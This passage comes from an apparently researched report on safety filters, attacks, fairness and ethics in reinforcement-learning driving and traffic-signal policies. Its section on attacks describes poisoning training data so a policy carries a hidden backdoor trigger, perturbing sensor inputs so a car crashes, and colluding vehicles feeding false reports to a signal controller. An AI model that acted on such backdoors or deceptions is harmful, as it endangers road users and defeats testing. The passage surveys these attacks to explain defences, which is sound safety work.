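| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 92.7 |

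In ordinary traffic the simple check did as well as the 11 networks, so most of the benefit seems to come from the safety rule itself. The extra networks helped when nearby cars sometimes forced their way into the test car's lane. Even so, 5 to 7 per cent of those drives ended in a collision, and on a three-lane road the collision rate rose from zero in normal traffic to 13.4 per cent. A car that cuts in can shorten the gap below the safe distance before the mask can act.

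The test car drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway, and the simulator gave it the exact position of every other car. Constrained RL did worse than RL with no safeguard in normal merging and exiting, which suggests the researchers tuned it poorly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against constrained RL in general.

### Control barrier functions

Steering and braking vary continuously, so a mask over a short list doesn't suit them. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a number h that is zero or more when the car is safe and negative when it is not. The filter accepts only controls that satisfy

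h(next step) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(now)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. For example, let h be the gap in metres, minus the distance the car covers in one second, minus 5. A car doing 25 m/s with a gap of 40 m has h = 10. With κ = 0.2, h may fall to 8 in the next step, and with κ = 0.8 it may fall to 2. A low κ makes the car ease off early, while a high one lets it close in and brake late. In either case h never becomes negative, provided that some available control always meets the condition.

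In dense traffic, there may be no control that satisfies the barrier condition. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets its planner violate the condition at a penalty, which engineers call slack. A small language model, trained with PPO, decides whether to keep the lane or move left or right. The planner, which looks two seconds ahead, then computes the steering and acceleration, subject to barrier conditions for the cars ahead and alongside.

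In 100 simulated 60-second drives at each of three traffic densities, the system succeeded in 100 per cent of drives in light traffic, 98 per cent in medium traffic and 84 per cent in dense traffic. A drive failed if there was a collision or the planner found no solution. Two earlier systems whose planners had no slack succeeded in 29 and 32 per cent of drives in light traffic, and in 2 per cent and none in dense traffic. Reducing the slack in the new system lowered its success rate on a separate four-lane test from 97.5 to 90 per cent.

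Slack therefore helped, but the barrier condition no longer holds whenever the planner uses that slack. The paper's full title includes "safety guarantees", yet up to 16 per cent of the dense-traffic drives may have ended in a crash.

### Waymo's check on each path

A filter can also check a whole planned path, and Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that does this. The parts of the company's large underlying model exchange both learned numbers that people cannot read and explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo says the explicit lists make it possible to check safety while the car is driving. The model also produces signals for validating paths.

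The company hasn't disclosed which rules the layer applies, how often it rejects a path or what the car does after a rejection. It also hasn't said whether the layer processes the sensor data independently. If the layer relies entirely on the model's list of objects, it can't check a path against a cyclist the model missed.

### The cost of caution

Longer safe gaps reduce the number of vehicles a lane can carry. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars can carry about 2,300 vehicles an hour with gaps of 42 m, but only about 1,200 with gaps of 83 m. If the rear car allowed for the front car stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 98 m even with the better brakes. Other drivers also tend to move into large gaps, so the car has to drop back again.

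Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They argue that regulators should set the numbers, because these determine what a driver may reasonably assume about other drivers. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars, which respond faster and brake more effectively than most people. Regulation would make the assumptions public, but some cars on the road might still not meet them.

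### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy trained with a filter that overrides unsafe actions may not learn from its own bad choices. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, the filter brakes instead, and the learning algorithm credits the good outcome to accelerating. The policy will then keep proposing to accelerate and will drive safely only while the filter works.

*Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes a barrier-function filter that adjusts the throttle and brake and deducts a penalty from the reward when it corrects an unsafe action. This penalty encourages the policy to stay away from the limit. The thesis reports better safety in simulation under disturbances and risky manoeuvres. A drawback is that someone again has to choose the size of the penalty.

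Chen found a way to avoid that choice for traffic lights. The training signal passes through the projection step, so the network learns how the correction changed its plan. Developers can also log how often a filter intervenes, as the engineers in Nashville did. If a new version of a policy needs more corrections than the old one, it relies more on the filter, even if the number of crashes hasn't changed.

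### Errors that the policy and filter share

A distance rule can be unsafe if its measurements are wrong. In the example with 6 m/s² of braking, if the front car is moving at 25 m/s but the sensors report 30 m/s, the filter accepts a gap of 42 m when the safe gap is 59 m. The policy uses the same measurement, so it cannot detect the error either. The filter offers no protection from an object that the sensors miss completely.

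Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each missed something in one hour out of 100,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would fail in about one hour out of 10 billion. But the errors may be related, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Yan and colleagues have not yet tested the highway mask against this problem, because they left perception for later work.

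### Several vehicles at once

No filter can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others close on every side may be unable to avoid a collision if one of them swerves. Avoiding such situations altogether would mean staying parked. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. It also implies that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held.

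RSS handles many vehicles by checking them one pair at a time. Each check along the lane sets a maximum acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest of these limits. This works only because the rules are designed not to conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could be required to brake and accelerate at the same time.

When the gaps in front and behind are both too short and the next lane is not free, the highway mask allows the car only to hold its speed. RSS would instead make the car brake for the vehicle in front and leave the driver behind responsible for the rear gap. Braking protects against a crash ahead, while holding speed protects against one from behind, so the two filters divide the risk between road users differently.

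### Attacks on sensors and training data

Learned policies also face deliberate attacks. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys 86 studies of attacks on RL and defences against them.

Some attacks change what a trained policy observes, either in the sensor data or through objects and markings on the road, so that the car leaves its lane or crashes. Others corrupt the rewards or examples used in training. The resulting policy may drive badly everywhere, or it may have a backdoor and drive normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the tests would have to include the trigger. Learned traffic signal controllers can also be attacked. In one simulation, cooperating vehicles sent false traffic reports to a controller to shorten their own journeys.

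End-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, are harder to protect than systems with separate stages, where engineers can inspect the detected objects before the planner uses them. In an end-to-end network, one disturbance can corrupt perception and planning together, and the error may not be visible until the car steers.

It is unclear how serious these threats are in practice. Demontis and colleagues found that researchers had tested most of the attacks only in simulators, often assuming that the attacker knew the network's internal details. Few studies accounted for weather, sensor noise or the short time available to compute an attack on a moving car. Some attacks are therefore less practical than they look, but little is known about how well real cars would resist them.

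The main defences work at different points:

- *Adversarial training* exposes the policy to simulated attacks while it learns. It offers no formal guarantee, and an unfamiliar attack may still succeed.
- *Regularisation* penalises a policy whose behaviour changes a lot after a small change in its input. Some versions come with a proven limit on how much reward an attack of a given size can cost.
- *Ensembles* combine the choices of several policies, so that an attacker has to mislead more than one.
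- *Detection and cleaning* look for tampered inputs and either flag them or try to repair them before the policy uses them.

Only one of the defences in the survey was designed specifically for driving. Detection is especially hard in driving because a car may have less than a second to notice the problem and respond.

A safety filter can help against a backdoor because it checks the action regardless of why the policy chose it. It helps much less when an attacker feeds false readings to both the policy and the filter. The Waterloo thesis demonstrates an attack on simulated cruise control that makes the policy overestimate how safe its situation is. A filter that used the same distance and speed readings would make the same error, so a filter meant to withstand attacks needs at least some sensors of its own.

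## Whose interests should a driving or traffic policy serve?

A policy with a sound reward and a reliable safety filter can still be controversial, because a choice that suits a passenger may not suit a cyclist. Which values the policy should follow and who has the right to choose them are separate questions that are easy to confuse. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. On this definition, writing a good reward cannot settle the matter permanently.

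### The Moral Machine

Much of the debate about the values of self-driving cars concerns crashes in which someone will die whatever the car does. These cases adapt the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asked visitors whether a self-driving car about to crash should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The cases varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

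The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. Visitors had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among the 492,921 visitors who gave personal details, the strength of these preferences varied with age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, but none of these factors reversed a preference.

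Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the largely Latin American cluster. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured people of high social status.

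There are several objections to using these answers to program cars:

- *The visitors chose themselves.* Awad and colleagues say that their sample may not represent any country's population, and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word.
- *The cases assume certainty.* Every visitor knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. A real car has only uncertain estimates of both.
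- *A majority can be wrong.* *Machine Ethics* argues that ethics does not consist in copying typical behaviour, and that parents would be outraged if schools taught children to imitate the majority.

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel appointed by the transport minister, would prohibit any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. This conflicts with one of the strongest public preferences, which is to spare the young. Awad and colleagues do not claim that policy must follow public preferences, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain its decision and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

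### Do trolley cases matter?

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), the philosopher Heather Roff argues that trolley cases are the wrong focus for debate about self-driving cars, because a car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, while a trolley case involves one choice with known results. A car that learns by reinforcement would also need to practise a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to tell it which outcome was right, which is exactly what people disagree about in a dilemma.

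Roff therefore turns to what she calls the value functions of these systems, meaning the goals that guide all their driving. Engineers must decide, for example, how much comfort to give up to save energy. Even the method for combining such goals favours some behaviour over others. These choices affect every trip, whereas a true trolley case may never occur.

Keeling (2019) gives the best reply in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, which answers similar arguments by other philosophers. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, but the law still helps explain how real gases behave. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one moral consideration to test whether it matters.

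In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, and the motorcycle will kill people in the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Most people would let it brake, which suggests that causing a death differs morally from allowing one. A reward function that penalised only deaths, whoever caused them, would favour hitting the motorcyclist.

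Keeling argues that uncertainty does not make such cases irrelevant, because a car that weighs risks still needs a value for each outcome. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian will step out and be hit unless the car brakes hard now, and a 1 in 100 chance that hard braking will sprain a passenger's neck. Braking is right if hitting the pedestrian is more than ten times as bad as the sprain. Comparing the two injuries requires a value judgement, even if the sensors can supply the probabilities.

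Keeling accepts that developers cannot simply give a car trolley cases as instructions, since the car could not determine how many people were involved or how likely each was to survive. Keeling and Roff therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Trolley cases can expose a bad principle, such as counting only deaths. They help much less in deciding how many seconds of a passenger's time justify a small risk to a cyclist, and a driving policy makes that kind of choice on nearly every trip.

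### Who bears the risk in ordinary driving?

When a car passes a cyclist, the distance it leaves divides the risk between the cyclist and others. A wider gap protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Waiting behind is safer for everyone but delays the passengers. In this invented example, the risks are serious injuries per billion passes, and "others" means the car's passengers and oncoming drivers.

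| Way of passing | Cyclist | Others | Total | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0 s |
| Same gap, quicker reactions | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 s |
| Wider gap | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 s |
| Widest gap | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 s |
| Wait until the road is clear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 s |

If the reward penalised every injury equally, the car would choose the wider gap when the penalty for delay was high and wait when it was low enough. Per billion passes, waiting prevents three more injuries than the wider gap but takes 10 billion seconds longer, or about 106 years for each injury prevented. Designers decide whether that is worthwhile when they set the weights, even if they never do this calculation.

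Speed involves the same trade-off. A *Los Angeles Times* column, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), describes a nine-year-old who ran into the street in front of a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked hard but still hit the child, who was not seriously injured. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. Driving at 10 mph past every school at drop-off time would protect some children but delay everyone behind the car.

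### What the official codes recommend

The German commission wrote 20 rules, which would allow automated cars to be licensed only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers. The rule on avoiding accidents calls for defensive, anticipatory driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The commission says that genuine choices between one life and another depend too much on the situation for anyone to program them in a way that is ethically beyond question.

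The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. But it thought developers might be justified in programming cars to minimise the number of injuries, provided that this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the decision is made. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

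The commission held that passengers have no duty to die for others, but that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A car therefore need not drive over a cliff to save people in the road, but it may not swerve onto a pavement and kill a bystander to save its passenger. It is not obvious whether a pedestrian crossing the road counts as involved.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Bonnefon, Černy and other experts advising the European Commission propose a measure for ordinary driving that compares the harm each group of road users suffers with its exposure, such as its share of the hours people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4 per cent of the hours and 12 per cent of the deaths, their ratio of harm to exposure would be 3. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce this ratio, for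 example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space.

The group's conditions are that the car can reliably recognise the vulnerable road users and that protecting them does not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that this protection would correct an existing inequality without valuing a cyclist's safety above a driver's.

The two codes could favour different choices in the passing example. The European conditions allow the wider gap, which lowers the risk to others from 4 with a human driver to 3, but rule out the widest gap, which raises it to 5. The German test of equal reduction, if it applied to ordinary driving, would favour keeping the same gap as a human driver but reacting more quickly, which halves the risk to both groups. The German rule on defensive driving favours waiting. Neither code specifies how much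 delay is acceptable.

The European group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. If a car has distributed risk fairly in the events leading up to a crash, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, its behaviour is acceptable by default. This approach suits a learned policy much better than a list of whom to save, because the policy has no separate procedure for dilemmas. But it makes the choices of speed and distance before the crash matter more.

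### Robotaxis become more assertive

Bindley (2025) writes in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to be known for their politeness. They let others go first at stop signs and could wait behind a double-parked vehicle for minutes. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

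Bindley spoke to people affected by the change. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, used to avoid taking Waymo's cars downtown because they got stuck. She now uses them there, though she sometimes notices how close they come to other cars. Marc Schreiber was on a pedestrian crossing when a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. He preferred the cars' old behaviour. Both were reacting to much the same change, but only Jeffries had chosen to use the service.

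Waymo told Bindley that over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. This is strong evidence that the service is safer than average human driving. But because the figure covers the whole period, it cannot show whether the more assertive version is as safe as the polite one, or whether pedestrians now bear a larger share of the remaining risk. Waymo also hasn't said whether it made the cars more assertive by changing a reward, a rule or something else.

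Ludwick's example of a hard choice was a stopped delivery truck. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck, as a human driver would. The European group would allow a car to break a traffic rule for safety if the car could explain why, but not for comfort or efficiency. By that standard, crossing the line to save time would be wrong unless the blocked street were itself a danger.

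### Safety per mile and the total amount of driving

Even a policy that treats everyone on the road fairly could harm a city by adding traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic deaths in San Francisco rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025 and injuries from 2,896 to 2,907, although Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These totals are weak evidence about Waymo because its cars do only part of the city's driving. The article's better argument is that robotaxis may draw people away from buses and trains or prompt extra trips.

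The article's own figures suggest that congestion is a bigger worry than injuries. It cites 92 per cent fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, and describes public transport as 95 per cent safer than cars. If those figures were comparable, and an ordinary car trip had a risk of 100, a Waymo trip would have a risk of 8 and a bus trip a risk of 5. Replacing one car trip would save 92 and replacing one bus trip would add 3, so the service would still reduce injuries if it replaced 30 bus trips for every car trip. But replacing bus trips would add traffic, and most of the people delayed by it would not be Waymo's passengers. A reward for a single car's trip doesn't include their delay.

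### The driver on the side street

A traffic signal determines more directly whose time counts. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street and no more arrive there. On the main road, three cars arrive in each step, and a green light clears up to five. As in the earlier junction example, the reward is minus the total number of cars queuing.

If the main road always has green, its queue stays at zero and the side-street car waits forever. The cost is 1 in every step, and with a discount factor g it adds up to

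1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

If the controller gives the side street one green, the waiting car leaves, but three cars queue on the main road, for a penalty of 3. In the next step the main road has green again. Three more cars arrive and five leave, so one remains, for a penalty of g. The queue then clears, and the total penalty is 3 + g.

| Discount factor | Cost of never serving the side street | Cost of serving it once |
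|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 3.9 |

The two costs are equal when g² + 2g − 2 = 0, which gives g = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Below that value, the best policy leaves the driver waiting forever. This can happen without anyone deciding that side-street drivers matter less. An engineer might lower the discount factor only to make training more stable, without noticing that it also affects how fairly the policy treats those drivers.

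The threshold also depends on the traffic. With two cars on the side street, it falls to about 0.41. If four cars arrive per step on the main road, it rises to about 0.89, so the discount factor of 0.9 in the earlier example is barely high enough to get the driver served. With five arrivals per step, the main road can never clear an extra queue, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

A different reward would solve the problem. If the penalty for a waiting car is 1 in its first step, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on, then with three arrivals per step, serving the side street still incurs a penalty of 3 + g. This is always less than 4, so the controller will never let the driver wait a fourth step, whatever the discount factor. A fixed maximum wait, enforced by a filter, would have a similar effect. Either way, someone has to decide how much delay to many drivers is justified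 to spare one driver a long wait. Total delay gives little weight to a few people, as with the small left-turn streams that a learned controller neglected in an earlier study.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, found the same result in training. They simulated an intersection of two one-way roads and rewarded a deep Q-learning controller for reducing the number of stops, as a stand-in for emissions. It learned never to change the lights. Cars on one road never stopped, while those on the other stopped once and then waited forever, which added no further stops. A controller rewarded for short waits switched the lights constantly, which caused many stops. An equal mix of the two rewards also left some cars waiting for a very long time.

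The researchers then let drivers approaching the junction vote every five seconds for fewer stops or shorter waits, and the controller chose its actions based on the votes. This avoided the endless red light and gave reasonable results on both measures, though never the best on either. Weighting each goal by its share of the vote generally worked better than following only the majority's choice.

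However, the test assigned each preference to half the drivers, regardless of which road they were on. On a real street, drivers on the busy road would have more reason to vote for fewer stops, and those on the quiet road for shorter waits. A lone driver on the quiet road would then lose every majority vote. Pedestrians and people living nearby had no vote in the test.

### Who should decide?

Developers decide by default whose interests a policy serves, because training cannot start without a reward. Roff regards both this choice and decisions to reshape cities for more automated cars as political. For example, she warns that delivery by self-driving car may mostly benefit affluent people who live near good shops, and do little for poor areas without a supermarket. A developer could build a technically excellent driving policy without considering these issues.

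If buyers and passengers choose the policy, companies competing for them have a reason to protect them at other people's expense. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes earlier research in which people wanted self-driving cars to sacrifice a passenger to save five or more pedestrians, but were reluctant to use such a car themselves. The same incentive applies to how assertively cars drive in everyday traffic, because passengers can switch to another service, while pedestrians can't choose which cars they encounter.

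In Keeling's account, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that society faces a collective choice and needs a compromise between people who disagree about values. Keeling accepts that a solution must be broadly acceptable, but denies that public acceptance is enough, because the public could agree on something immoral, such as building cars that favour the rich. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a middle course, favoured by some scholars, that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

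Many engineers would rather leave such questions to law and technical standards, and there is a good case for this. A car company has no mandate to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear. Public rules apply to every manufacturer, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a reckless one, and other road users can learn what to expect. Lawmakers also answer to voters. The Mobileye researchers who proposed formal distance rules similarly argued that regulators should set the numbers.

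Developers who follow the law still have to make many of the choices that determine who waits and who bears the risk. The law sets a speed limit but seldom specifies how far below it to drive past a school. No traffic law sets a discount factor, and rules can conflict, as with the double yellow line.

Governments also disagree about which of them should regulate self-driving cars. After a Waymo car killed a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, a local politician proposed a non-binding resolution to move regulation from the state to the counties, the *Los Angeles Times* column reports, but the resolution failed. In Santa Monica, Waymo and the city are suing each other over noise at charging sites, where neighbours complain of constant beeping. Residents affected by such a nuisance may have little influence on the body that licenses the cars.

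Public authorities could sensibly set the results they want and leave developers to find the reward weights that achieve them. The European group's ratio of harm to exposure suits this, because a regulator could calculate it for pedestrians and cyclists without seeing a company's reward. For traffic signals, a town could set a maximum wait for every approach and crossing. The German commission adds that developers' guidance for programming the cars should be public and that an independent body should review it. That would help with choices that don't show up in crash statistics, such as how soon a car moves off after a pedestrian has passed its bumper.

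## How can values be built into a learned policy?

Once someone has decided how much risk a cyclist should bear, or how long one driver may wait so that others can keep moving, engineers have to put that decision in a form that training can use. They can write it into the reward, set a limit on a separate cost function, learn it from people's choices, or let road users vote while the system runs. They can also settle some conflicts when they design the system. Researchers have tried most of these methods, but only in simulation.

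### Counting the risk to other people

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) penalise the car for endangering itself or other people before any collision happens, whereas an ordinary driving reward penalises a collision afterwards. For each path the car plans, software estimates the probability of a collision with each nearby road user at each moment and multiplies it by the harm the collision would cause. The path's risk is the highest of these products.

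Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the sudden change in speed a road user would suffer:

change in speed = closing speed × other party's mass / combined mass

If a 1,500 kg car collides with a 90 kg cyclist at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The formula therefore assigns most of the harm to the cyclist without any special rule for cyclists.

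The cost is a weighted sum of three terms: the average risk, the average gap in risk between pairs of road users, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because of the second term, the cost can fall when one road user's risk rises and nobody else's falls. Suppose that the car faces a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.07. The average is 0.04 and the gap 0.06, which add up to 0.10 if both terms have a weight of 1. Raising the car's risk to 0.07 raises the average to 0.07 but removes the gap, so the sum falls to 0.07. With two road users, this happens whenever the gap's weight is more than half the average's.

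The policy chooses a target speed, a position across the road and how far ahead to plan, while conventional controllers do the steering and braking. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. Some versions subtracted the cost from the reward, and others used constrained RL. A "selfish" cost counted only the risk to the car itself. The table shows average risks, using the strictest limit for versions that had one. Versions with memory can use past observations as well as the current one.

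| Training | Whose risk the cost counts | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, with memory | No cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from reward, with memory | Everyone's | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost subtracted from reward, with memory | The car's | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Limit on cost, no memory | Everyone's | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Limit on cost, with memory | Everyone's | 0.071 | 0.029 |
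| Limit on cost, with memory | The car's | 0.099 | 0.041 |

Compared with the ordinary reward, the best version cut the risk to others by 82 per cent and its selfish counterpart by 75 per cent, so most of the gain came from careful driving in general. Counting everyone added less, and how much it added depended on the limit. With a somewhat looser limit, the risk to others was 0.088 for the version that counted everyone and 0.157 for the selfish one.

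It is harder to tell whether a limit works better than a penalty. The limit without memory did worse than the penalty with memory, and Li and Okhrin report only one setting of the penalty. The best version also replayed rare, dangerous moments more often during training. Without this replay, the risk to others was 0.165, about the same as with the penalty.

In one test scene, the car came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue in the opposite lane. The best version stayed behind the cyclist, while the others tried to squeeze past, and its risk to others never rose above about 0.1. The risk measure leaves out passenger delay, so it doesn't show whether a policy waits longer than necessary.

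Li and Okhrin took their harm formula from a planner that Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2023, which doesn't use RL. By Li and Okhrin's account, that planner scores candidate paths on total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility and a limit on personal risk, with weights that follow regional guidelines. An engineer can look up why such a planner rejected a path and change a weight without retraining, but the car has to predict everyone's movements and score every path while it drives. Li and Okhrin's policy needs the predictions only during training, but changing the weights would require retraining it.

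### Weighted sums and limits

A weighted sum and a limit can lead to different manoeuvres, even with the same figures. In this invented example, a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Risk is the number of serious injuries to cyclists per billion manoeuvres. Each of the last three columns adds the delay to the risk multiplied by a weight, and the manoeuvre with the lowest total is chosen. A weight of 1 means one injury counts as much as a billion seconds of delay.

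| Manoeuvre | Delay (s) | Risk | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 1.25 | Total, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely now | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Follow briefly, then pass with a moderate gap | 6 | 6 | 12 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Follow until the road is clear | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |

The car passes closely when the weight is below 1.25 and follows until the road is clear when it is above. No weight makes the moderate pass the best choice, so an engineer who raises the weight gradually will see the car switch directly from the most dangerous manoeuvre to the slowest.

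Limiting the risk of each manoeuvre to 6 changes the answer to the moderate pass, because the limit rules out the close pass and the moderate pass is the quicker of the remaining two.

But constrained RL usually limits the average risk. The quickest way to keep that average at 6 is to pass closely half the time and follow until the road is clear the other half, which cuts the average delay from 6 seconds to 5. Half the cyclists would then get the close pass that the limit was meant to prevent. To protect each cyclist, a designer has to limit the risk of each manoeuvre, for example with a safety filter.

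Limits also have a weakness, because they don't reward doing better than required. If following until the road is clear took 6.1 seconds, the limit of 6 would still select the moderate pass, although exceeding the limit by a tenth of a second would cut the risk by two thirds. A limit of 1 would rule out all three manoeuvres and leave the car with no permitted option. Designers can combine the two methods by setting a limit on what nobody should have to bear and using a weighted sum for everything else.

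Multi-objective RL trains a policy on several goals at once. According to *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on traffic signals, it relies on either weighted rewards or Pareto-based optimisation. Pareto-based methods search for options that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. All three manoeuvres in the table meet this condition when compared with one another, so somebody still has to choose between them.

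### Fair waits at traffic lights

Research on signal control has moved from weighting fairness towards limiting unfairness. An early experiment in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared two controllers at a simulated junction with eight lanes. One minimised the average wait over all lanes. The other used the generalised Gini index, which ranks the lanes by how long their drivers wait and gives the worst lanes the most weight. The second controller spread the waits much more evenly between lanes and raised the average wait by only 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 to 427.05 simulator steps. The results were preliminary and cover one junction.

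*Fairness-aware multi-agent reinforcement learning and visual perception for adaptive traffic signal control* (Fang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) combines throughput and fairness in a single value function. Two of these researchers also worked on *Vehicle-Level Fairness-Oriented Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the fairness term with a cap on the longest wait of any vehicle in the lanes at a junction and makes traffic flow as well as possible within that cap. They reason that waits need not be equal. A driver on a quiet side street, for instance, may care little whether others wait less, as long as the light changes within a minute or two.

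Reported results from three simulated networks, two of them based on real places, show fairer waits with no loss of average efficiency. But training enforces the cap on waiting times by penalizing violations, so a town that wants to guarantee a maximum wait would still need a safety filter.

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, limit the signals rather than waiting times. They cap each light's green time and the number of times in a row that the controller may skip a light or a whole phase. An extra network learns to predict the penalty for breaking these limits, because the usual estimates are unstable early in training. On three datasets from real road networks, they report gains of 10 to 13 per cent over three other multi-agent methods.

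These limits depend on one another. The software counts a skipped light only when the phase changes, so a controller that never changed the lights would never add a skip. It would violate only the limit on green time. The skip penalty is also an average over all the lights in the network. With 16 junctions of 12 lights each, a controller that permanently skipped one light would incur a penalty of 1/192, or about 0.005. If the limit on that penalty were 0.01, the controller would meet it while the drivers at that light waited forever.

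### Letting drivers vote

Korecki and colleagues built a voting system for a simulated junction in which drivers choose between fewer stops and shorter waits. They train a separate deep Q-learning network for each goal, and the votes determine how much weight each network gets.

The networks' estimates are on different scales, so the software first converts each network's estimates into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that the network for fewer stops estimates −4 for keeping the current green and −5 for switching. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The network for shorter waits estimates −12 and −9, which gives 0.05 and 0.95. If 60 per cent of the drivers vote for fewer stops and 40 per cent for shorter waits, the scores are

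keep: 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.46

switch: 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.54

The light changes even though most drivers voted for fewer stops, because keeping it green would be much worse for waiting times than switching would be for stops. If 70 per cent of the votes were for fewer stops, the light would stay green. Unlike a simple majority vote, this method therefore protects a minority when the majority has little to lose.

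Because the weights come from the votes, the controller can adapt to changes in drivers' preferences without retraining. Engineers could also add a goal later, such as less noise, by training one more network. The researchers have tested only two goals. With two, a driver has no reason to vote dishonestly, but with three or more, some could gain by misreporting what they want.

Korecki and colleagues also compared voting with a single network whose reward multiplied the two goals. In light traffic, the multiplied reward led to fewer stops and shorter waits. In heavy traffic, voting did about as well as the better of the two fixed combinations on each measure. So far, the advantage of voting has more to do with who sets the weights than with better traffic flow.

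### Learning ethics from two raters

Another method learns the reward from people's judgements of moral dilemmas. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. The team wrote 200 cases, each a list of 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The numbers match what the CARLA simulator provides, but the team did not run the cases in it.

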